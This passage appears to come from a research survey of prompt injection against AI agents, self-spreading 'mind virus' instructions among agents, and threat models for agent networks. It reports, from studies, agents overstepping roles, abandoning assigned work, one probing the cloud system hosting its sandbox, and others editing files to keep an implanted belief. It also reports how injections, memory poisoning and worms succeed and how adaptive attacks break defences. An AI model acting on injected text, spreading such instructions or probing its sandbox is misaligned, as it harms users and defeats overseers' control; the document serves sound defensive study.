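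Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual agents automatically produces coordination. The Mythos 5 results are partly evidence against this, because that model did best at ending the backend conflict, resisting the lying scout and combining hidden facts. But it could also lock its colleagues out faster, and its eventual truce would not help anyone who needed the server before then.

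## Experiments on prompt injection against agents with tools

In early experiments on prompt injection, people mostly typed hostile instructions into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can inject instructions without interacting with the model directly, by planting them in material that an application fetches in normal use. The paper demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat assistant and on test applications built with GPT-4.

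These demonstrations proved that indirect injection could work, and researchers then built benchmarks to measure how often it does. One of the most widely used is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent handles simulated email, banking, travel bookings and team messages. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text in data that a tool returns.

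### Three measures, with an example

Prompt injection benchmarks measure how often the agent completes the user's task, how often it carries out the attacker's instruction, and how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness. Suppose Ana's company tests her assistant on 100 errands, first with clean email and then with a hostile instruction hidden in one message per errand. The company then repeats both tests with a filter that removes suspicious passages.

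| Result out of 100 errands | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Errand completed, no attack | 80 | 68 |
| Errand completed and nothing harmful done, under attack | 60 | 62 |
| Attacker's instruction carried out | 30 | 5 |

The filter cuts the attack success rate from 30 to 5 percent. It also makes the assistant fail 12 errands it would otherwise have completed, even when nobody is attacking. The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because an assistant that refused every errand would have a rate of zero.

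The filter's value depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a hijacked assistant can do. If one errand in 1,000 involves a hostile email, 10,000 errands include ten attacks. Over those 10,000 errands, the filter would prevent two or three hijackings but stop the assistant from completing about 1,200 errands, or roughly 480 for each hijacking prevented. That is worthwhile if a hijacked assistant can empty a bank account, but not if it can only mislabel an email.

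The table also doesn't show whether the assistant booked Ana's meeting in any of the 30 hijacked runs. It may have done so in some, and she would then see the right result and have no reason to look further.

### Where the hostile text enters

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool results, but the harness builds the prompt from several sources, and an attacker can use any of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify attacks partly by how long they persist, which depends on the source the attacker uses.

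| Route | Who can put text there | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post on it | Usually one session |
| Email or invitation | Anyone who knows the address | Each time the agent reads the message |
| Searchable document collection | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Until someone removes it from the index |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | As long as the tool stays installed |
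| Stored memory | Anyone whose words the agent saves | Across later, unrelated tasks |

Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked route for prompt injection. They are part of the prompt, so hostile text in one can influence an agent that never uses the tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that look legitimate to an agent and use such text to extract private data.

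Attackers can also plant hostile records in an agent's memory to affect later tasks. In a 2025 experiment called MINJA, which Chu cites, attackers could only send the agent queries, as any user can, but still planted records in its memory 98.2 percent of the time. That figure doesn't include whether the agent later retrieved the record and acted on it, which the attack also requires.

None of the benchmarks among the 116 papers Chu surveyed tests attacks that persist across sessions. The success rates below therefore apply mainly to text that an agent reads and acts on immediately. They also do not cover instructions that spread between agents.

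### What happened when the public attacked

A benchmark contains only the attacks its designers thought of, so researchers have also paid the public to find new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The average success rate was 27.1 percent for indirect injection and 5.7 percent when participants addressed the agent directly. For actions the agent was forbidden to take, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent, respectively.

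Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives only 3.4 percent, so the published averages must use a different denominator. These averages are more useful for comparing the two routes than for estimating the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stricter contest in which an attack usually counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent sorting email to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran the contest with support from AISI and several of the developers whose models were targets.

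The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against some models with similar science scores, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

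Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore often reuse an attack that beat the strongest model, but attacks collected against weak models are a poor test of strong ones.

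Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, but someone with more skill, time or computing power than the participants could do better. The contest also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have changed how well they resisted attacks.

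### How repeated tries add up

A low success rate protects an agent only if the attacker cannot keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent, that chance is 5 percent after ten tries, 39 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 200.

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 finding that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within about 20 tries. Instead, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th try, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts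 in a restricted coding environment. A model's average can therefore hide the difference between tasks that are almost safe and tasks that an attacker will almost certainly compromise.

Gray Swan used attacks from its contests to build a benchmark that estimates the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The results below come from two system cards, which are developers' safety reports on their models: Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

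| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The two companies used almost the same number of attacks, about 1,800, but different safeguards, so comparisons between them are rough. The improvement within each company is large but may still not be enough for a widely used product, because an attacker can send one email to many inboxes. If 100,000 agents read it and each had a 0.1 percent chance of obeying, about 100 would do so.

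### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

An attacker can study a defence built around known attacks before choosing how to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers.

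In each round of the study's *adaptive* attacks, a program proposes several attacks, tries them against the defended system and uses those that come closest to succeeding to produce the next set. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and the adaptive attacks raised most of these rates above 90 percent. Two defences add markers or reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Separate filters that look for hostile text did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90 percent of attacks,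 and the fourth let through 71 percent.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person would beat the program.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They acknowledge that a filter that fails this test may still stop careless criminals. But their result shows that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is not evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

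Newer models show the same problem. When Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers succeeded within 15 tries in 2.0 percent of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. In the September results, the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed how it ran the test, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole rise.

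Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios, and Gray Swan trains it on those scenarios. In September, Anthropic published results for the existing version and for a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The *probes* in the last column are a safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

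| Model, with extended reasoning | Tries that succeeded, older Shade | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one. A company that chose Opus 5 because of the first result would have chosen badly if it later faced the newer attacker. Even when Fable 5.1 was used with probes, the newer version of Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

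Fable 5.1's own failures are harder to judge, because the older Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests. Anthropic's product diverts requests to Opus 4.8 when they look related to hacking. Every successful attack by the newer version of Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The diverted requests may have been the more dangerous ones, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. It does show that diverting requests to guard against hacking can expose an agent to prompt injection.

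These tests are harsher than most real attacks, since the attacker practises on the exact scenarios and nobody blocks it after repeated failures. However, they are too mild in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against the newest model might do better.

### Whether training can solve the problem

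The best argument for training is the progress developers have made with it. In September, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 scenarios that involved operating a graphical interface, with 200 tries in each. Seven months earlier, Shade had succeeded against Opus 4.6 in more than three-quarters of cases with the same number of tries. The tests may have changed, but the difference is large.

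OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues give a reason to expect this approach to work better than the defences they broke. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, whereas generating new attacks during training made models substantially more robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

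OpenAI's results seem to have the same limit. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks as 3.77 percent. OpenAI reports 0.21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. The improvement was only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from people outside OpenAI. The two tests count success differently, but adjusting for this with the formula for repeated tries raises the threefold figure only to about three and a half.

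Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. In Gray Swan's contest, for example, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

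Supporters of system design, such as David C, prefer to limit what a confused model can do. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from attacks that worked across many models. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder notes this in an article suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for web browsing.

That suggestion rests on a test in which no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's later browser test helps separate the model's contribution from the surrounding software's. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming text and outgoing actions, none succeeded. But testers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then replayed them, so they had no chance to adapt them to the safeguards.

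Safeguards of this kind are part of the system, but they still rely on a model to recognise an attack, and Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested. The stronger argument for system design is that it can set limits that hold even when every model involved is fooled, such as preventing an agent that reads strangers' email from sending money. These limits also restrict what the agent can do for its user, so better training is still valuable for agents that need broad powers.

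The two sides disagree mainly about how low training can push the success rate of a determined attacker. A developer could test this by letting outside attackers train against its finished model and publishing how their success rate grows with the time and money they spend. If the rate levelled off near zero, training alone might be enough for many tasks. If it kept rising with the budget, as the two versions of Shade suggest it might, an agent's safety would depend on what the agent could do after an attack succeeded.

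## Experiments on instructions that spread from agent to agent

A prompt injection normally affects only the agents that read the attacker's text. If the text also gets an agent to pass it on, it can reach agents that the attacker has no way to contact. Such text is a *self-propagating instruction*, and researchers often compare it to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Researchers have built several of these instructions since 2024, mostly in simulations or against software they wrote themselves.

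### How an instruction spreads

Suppose a stranger emails a hostile instruction to Ana, and her assistant later writes to an agent at Ben's firm. Four things must happen before the instruction can take over Ben's agent too.

| Step | What has to happen | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The harness puts the text in the agent's prompt | The agent's search does not find it, or other material crowds it out |
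| Acceptance | The agent does what the text asks | The model ignores the request or recognises an attack |
| Storage | The text outlasts the session in a file, mailbox or memory | The agent saves it somewhere it rarely looks |
| Passing on | The agent leaves the text where another agent will read it | The agent forgets, or rewords the text until it no longer works |

If each step worked 80 percent of the time, the instruction would complete the cycle 41 percent of the time, and twice in a row only 17 percent of the time. But an infected agent, meaning one that has accepted the instruction and may pass it on, can write to many others, which may make up for these losses. An agent that passes the text on immediately also doesn't need to store it.

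Agents can also spread harm by breaking into machines, which these experiments do not cover. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, tested in a contained network, that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. The worm depends on flaws in the machines and would work even if no other agent read its text.

### The demonstrations of 2024

The first well-known example was Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested it on an email assistant they had written, using their own emails and the models Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. The assistant stored incoming mail and looked up relevant messages whenever it drafted a new one. If it retrieved an email containing the hostile instruction, it could copy the instruction into the draft, along with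 private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant would then store that email and could pass the instruction on in the same way.

In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues measured each step on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, a failed energy company whose internal mail is public. The assistant now ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it retrieved 20 emails for each draft, the whole cycle succeeded in about one in five replies. Often the assistant failed to retrieve the hostile email, because it selected messages by their similarity to the one it was writing. Even when it retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox, it missed one version of the hostile email 23 percent of the time and another about 80 percent of the time.

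The researchers also passed the instruction through chains of 20 employees, this time guaranteeing that each assistant retrieved it. Assistants copied it exactly and leaked data more than 90 percent of the time until the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many other emails the assistant read. Models that follow instructions precisely are also good at copying hostile ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100 percent throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64 percent.

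The later conference version, Cohen (2025), reports that each infected email client would infect 20 more within one to three days. At a success rate of one in five, the assistant would have to write to about 100 different people in that time. The experiments also had no human users, who might have noticed private details and strange instructions in a draft before sending it. The instruction cannot control where an email goes, so the stolen details reach the victim's correspondents rather than the attacker, which limits what the attacker gains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the work established feasibility, and notes that it did not involve a worm spreading on public email systems.

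In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a much larger network of up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images. The simulation paired agents at random in each round. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the picture. The researchers altered one picture so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a particular harmful sentence. Nearly all the agents had produced the sentence within 27 to 31 rounds.

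Gu and colleagues present this as the result of infecting a single agent, but to save computing power, they planted the picture in 1,024 agents in the million-agent run. By their formula, starting with one agent would have added about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut doesn't change the basic result. Runs with 256 agents started with one infected agent, and nearly all the agents were infected by round 24.

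Using a picture matters more, because a written instruction infected no agents when Gu and colleagues tried to spread it through the same kind of network. They had calculated the changes to the picture from the model's internal workings, which an attacker can do with an open model but not directly with a closed one. In some failed runs, the picture kept spreading but agents stopped producing the harmful sentence as their conversations changed.

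In an experiment called *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got written instructions to spread between agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested chains of agents that passed work along, and simulated towns in which 10 to 50 agents talked and remembered their conversations. In the towns, the infection died out unless the attack also manipulated the scores that determined which memories the agents recalled, since an agent cannot repeat an instruction it never recalls.

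### Attacks that do not need copies

An attacker can take over a group of agents without using an instruction that copies itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) examines frameworks in which software or a lead agent divides a job among several agents. The attacker plants text in a web page or file that one agent reads while handling a user's ordinary request. The text targets the information the agents use to coordinate, changing which agent acts next and what it does.

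In Ana's case, a hostile invitation might distort the calendar agent's report. If the assistant trusts that report, it could hand a job to a third agent with powers that the calendar agent lacks. In the paper's experiments, such hijacking worked even where earlier attacks had failed against the same models and frameworks. This suggests that a model's resistance to hostile web pages does not reliably predict how it will treat the same material when another agent reports it. The attack also needs fewer steps than a worm, because the text only has to get through the system once.

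*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents, and 31.2 percent of the attacks succeeded before the researchers added defences. The figure covers the broader category of attacks that exploit trust between agents, so it doesn't measure how often instructions spread themselves from one agent to another.

Agents can also influence one another without any visible instruction. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, gave one agent a hidden bias by adding apparently unrelated text to its prompt. The bias spread through ordinary conversation to the rest of a six-agent network, weakening but not disappearing. A filter that looks for hostile commands would find none, but a slight preference is much less useful to an attacker than a command that an agent carries out.

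Other researchers have tested attacks on systems closer to real products. In one demonstration, AgentHopper, an instruction spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review that includes AgentHopper, divides attacks into seven stages. Two of the three AI worms it covers completed five stages, and worms on the whole got further than any other category of attack. The review covers only attacks that somebody chose to demonstrate or publish, so it does not show how often such attempts fail.

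### A coding team with one infected member

The most detailed study is by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic. They define a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that makes agents spread it once they adopt it. The agents in this study had to persuade one another through ordinary messages, whereas the instruction in Morris II made the assistant copy a block of text. The researchers created their texts with an automated search, in which a model repeatedly rewrote them and a program kept the ones that spread best.

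In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. The researchers infected one agent with a belief through its standing instructions, then tested whether it could convert the others when all it could do was send messages. Two of the beliefs were mostly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI). An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief when the experiment ended.

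The harmless beliefs spread to at least some agents of nearly every model. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned their assignments so they could write software to translate whale calls. They also planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

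Infected Gemini agents often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not adopted the belief, but their actions were usually milder. In just one of 20 trials, an agent went as far as probing the cloud system that hosted its sandbox. Agents more often changed files so that the belief would persist.

Most of the infections came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let it contact only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the beliefs rarely spread past that second agent. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker who can message every agent has little need for instructions that spread on their own.

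### Longer chains and identity files

The second setting tested whether an instruction could survive many such steps. Two agents, each with its own computer, met for ten turns. The harness then erased their conversation, so an infected agent could carry the instruction to its next meeting only in its files. Besides an ordinary memory file, each agent had an *identity file*, which described its character and goals. The harness added this file to the agent's standing instructions every time the agent started. OpenClaw does the same, and an agent can edit the file itself.

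Beliefs could spread over ten meetings but often changed along the way. A message about American dominance became a remark about how much agents depend on the Linux computers they run on. The diluted versions spread about as well as the originals, so a high infection rate did not mean the original idea had survived. Texts lasted better when agents copied them word for word.

The researchers also tested instructions to take specific actions. They found texts that got agents to advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a user's files, delete files or install an unknown program, and these spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Instructions to steal secrets never spread among the Claude agents and had only some success with the Gemini agents.

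How well an instruction spread depended greatly on where the infected agent kept it.

| Where the agent kept the instruction | Infected the next agent | Failed because the sender did not pass it on | Failed because the receiver did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, after infection by another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

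The 55 percent is an average, and the first agent in each chain exceeded it. That agent's identity file contained only the instruction, so the agent almost always tried to pass the instruction on. Later agents' files usually contained both the instruction and OpenClaw's default text about being helpful.

Most of the difference between 55 and 17 percent comes from the sender. After restarting, agents that had the instruction in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it. When they tried to pass it on, they succeeded a little over half the time, compared with about 71 percent for agents that had caught the instruction and kept it in their identity file. However, the agents chose where to save the text, and those that put it in an ordinary file may have been less convinced from the start. Moving the instruction out of the identity file might therefore not reduce infections by as much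 as the table suggests.

In runs of 20 meetings, all four instructions survived to the end, and some changed in ways that made them spread better than the originals. This is only weak evidence that such texts could evolve without an author, because the researchers deleted all other files between meetings, which removed most of what might have distracted the agents.

### What made agents resist

A short warning in the identity file about self-propagating ideas completely stopped the four instructions from spreading. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the instruction from its own file. Papadopoulos and colleagues then used their search to look for texts that would spread despite the warning, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. After more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one agent.

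The result is encouraging but less conclusive than it sounds. Published defences against prompt injection also looked nearly perfect until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with more computing power and human testers. The search used in *Mind Viruses* tended to produce texts that openly asked agents to spread them, which is what the warning told agents to look for. *Mind Viruses* acknowledges that a subtler text, or one that combined self-propagation with a stronger method of overriding a model's instructions, might spread despite the warning.

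Agents with a task were also harder to infect, mainly because infected agents kept working on their tasks and did not pass the instruction on. Agents with an empty identity file and no task were the most vulnerable. A well-defined personality gave little protection. For example, one agent told to behave like a pirate accepted the harmful instruction in pirate language.

Resistance varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction even when the researchers planted it in the model's own identity file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so with an empty identity file. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had developed most of the texts against Haiku, so texts developed against GPT-5.4 might have infected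 it even more easily.

At least some newer models are much better than those of 2024 at recognising self-propagating instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied Morris II almost every time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a similar request as a worm. The two tests used different texts and different kinds of agent, so comparing them does not show how large the improvement is. Neither test covered GPT-6 Astra, which came out after *Mind Viruses*.

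The infectious texts shared a peculiar style, with frequent talk of consciousness, survival and "resonance". Most of these themes appeared about as often when the researchers had the same model write new texts and did no selection, so the style comes largely from the model. Removing it usually made the harmful beliefs spread less well, but some texts spread well without it.

### The search for spread on Moltbook

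Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for similar cases outside the laboratory in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts dating up to March 18, 2026. They removed one large cryptocurrency spam campaign, which halved the total, and used keywords to narrow the rest to about 35,000. A Claude model judged that about 2,000 of these, from about 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

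The researchers looked for later posts that shared links, unusual phrases or general content with these attempts. They found no clear case in which an agent picked up an instruction from another agent and then infected a third. In the largest campaign, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in everything they posted. Seven accounts produced most of the traffic, and they posted at such regular intervals that one person probably controlled them all. A few other agents did as the posts asked, but their activity stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet.

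Posts promoting Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents, were a partial exception. They attracted more independent activity, and some of it continued after the main promoter slowed down. The religion was popular with people online, so human owners may have told their agents to join. Fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the installation instructions that would have changed a new member's identity file.

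The finding that nothing spread over several steps therefore holds for the posts the search could trace, apart from this one doubtful case. But a few accounts wrote many of the 2,000 posts, so they do not count as 2,000 independent attempts. The keywords also favoured explicit requests, so the search would have missed a subtle influence such as the one in *Thought Virus*. The researchers also could not see private messages or the files on owners' computers, where an agent might have stored and obeyed an instruction without posting about it.

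### From the laboratory to real networks

The Moltbook result agrees with an experiment on the same researchers' private imitation of the site, where an instruction had to spread through public posts instead of direct messages. A long search produced posts that infected one agent, but none that got that agent to write a post that could infect another, even when the action was harmless. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other discussions on the site influenced what they wrote until the instruction was too vague to work. The researchers had moderate success only when they added conventional malware that changed the identity file directly, and they tested that version for just one step.

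The setups that produced successful chains removed many of these obstacles. Each agent interacted with exactly one other agent, received that agent's messages automatically and usually had no other work. It could also rewrite its own standing instructions, which many commercial agents cannot do. Earlier demonstrations were simplified in similar ways, such as through the guaranteed retrieval in the longer Morris II tests and the albums in *Agent Smith*. Later experiments have used fuller versions of OpenClaw. One of them, *ClawWorm*, spread instructions through both conversations and infected skills. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which concerns spread across different agent platforms, was also confined to controlled research environments.

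In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. The agents had few tools and little time, and a determined attacker could put far more effort into finding a text that works. The Hugging Face breach also shows that when agents already have a reason to want a plan, it can spread quickly through a real network without any text that orders them to recruit others.

Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless think that attackers currently have easier options. An attacker who takes over one agent in a coding team often gains access to the machine they all use, so infecting the rest adds little. On a site like Moltbook, an attacker can flood the network with automated posts, as the seven accounts did. A self-propagating instruction takes more effort to develop, may fail on a different model, and has to overcome each model's training against harmful requests.

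This could change as companies use more specialised agents. An agent that reads outside email may have no access to the payment system, while an agent that can make payments may receive messages only from inside the company. An attacker would then need an instruction that could pass through several agents to reach the one with the right permissions. Such an infection would also be hard to remove, because any agent the company missed could reinfect the ones it had cleaned.

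## Threat models and simple mathematics of agent networks

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who might harm it, what they can do and which attacks the designers intend to stop. Ana's company might start with a stranger who wants to see the director's appointments and can send calendar invitations but can't log in to anything. The company would then test its defences against hostile text in invitations. A bribed employee falls outside this model, and a defence that stops the stranger may not stop the employee.

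It can be hard to identify the attacker in an agent network. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) notes that harmful intent may come from a person, from something an agent learned in training, or from a person's broad goal that agents pursue in their own way. A threat model that listed only outside attackers would have missed the Hugging Face breach. The damage may look the same whatever the source, but stricter access rules help against a person, while a badly trained agent needs different training.

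### How the main threat models differ

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort threats by what agents do to one another or do together. Their ten categories include swarm attacks, in which many agents overwhelm a target, and cascades, in which a local failure spreads through the system. They deliberately include threats that few people have yet seen in practice.

Chu instead classifies attacks by the part of the system they enter and how long they take to do harm. There are seven layers, from the language model up to the rules and records used to hold someone accountable, and four time classes. A hostile invitation that takes effect at once belongs in a different time class from one that the assistant saves to memory and acts on six weeks later. Chu also offers a proof that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from the definitions,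 but it is a useful reminder that a filter on Ana's incoming email won't find a false note already in her assistant's memory.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers only prompt injection. Three of its 14 attack routes go through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents, and three through the agent that directs the others.

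Working engineers are probably most familiar with the list from OWASP (2025). OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks, consulted more than 100 experts to choose ten risks for agents. The longest list is in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a reply to NIST's call for evidence.

| Threat model | How it divides the subject | Source of the entries | What it measured |
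|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Ten kinds of threat | Earlier research and anticipation | No attack rates |
| Chu | Seven layers and four time classes | 116 papers | How much research covers each combination |
| *Beyond Single-Model Injection* | 14 routes in four groups | The researchers' analysis | Success rates on one system of six agents |
| OWASP | Ten risks | Expert judgement | No attack rates |
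| Nguyen and colleagues | 193 threats in nine groups | A language model's suggestions, which experts reviewed | How well 16 security frameworks cover the threats |

### What they agree on

All five treat messages, delegated authority and identity as weak points, and all but *Beyond Single-Model Injection* also cover memory. The Frontier Model Forum likewise writes that choices about memory, tool permissions and delegation can limit or amplify an agent's weaknesses.

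Messages can spread an attack because agents tend to trust each other. In an example from *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a compliance agent reads a tool result containing an instruction to approve every request. It then sends an approval to the lead agent, which acts on it without checking again. Hostile text saved in shared memory can have the same effect on agents that never exchanged a message with the agent that saved it.

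Delegation can hide how much power a person is handing over. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who approves a request to "schedule follow-up emails" and sets off five tools, including one that searches 50,000 customer records. Logs also may not show which agent did what, because most companies, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note, let agents use a person's or a service's existing credentials.

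This agreement is less independent than it looks, because John Sotiropoulos, Keren Katz and Ron Del Rosario, who led the work on OWASP's list, also contributed to the agenda by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues.

### Which categories rest on measurements

Injection through tool results has the best evidence. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, it succeeded in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 31.2 percent across all 14 attack routes. The paper also reports that four of the six agents (67 percent) overstepped their permitted role at least once. These figures describe one system that the researchers chose. In Gray Swan's much larger contest, only 3.2 percent of indirect injections succeeded.

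The categories specific to networks have weaker support. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list with example incidents for six of the ten risks. It gave none for identity abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or people's excessive trust in agents, although it said of the whole list that "these are not theoretical risks".

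Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review now ties known flaws or breaches to nearly every category. In the Hugging Face breach, any agent could post under another's name, which added a case of insecure messages. Incidents prove that a category is real, but they don't show how common it is. The categories also overlap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten, so adding up incidents by category would count some incidents several times.

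Research effort is uneven too. Chu assigned the 116 papers to positions on the grid, making 144 assignments because some papers covered more than one position. Only 15 assignments concerned coordination between agents, and nine concerned slow-acting threats in the top three layers, where Chu believes the most severe threats lie. Chu made all the assignments alone and did not measure severity, so the shortage of research is better established than the severity of the threats.

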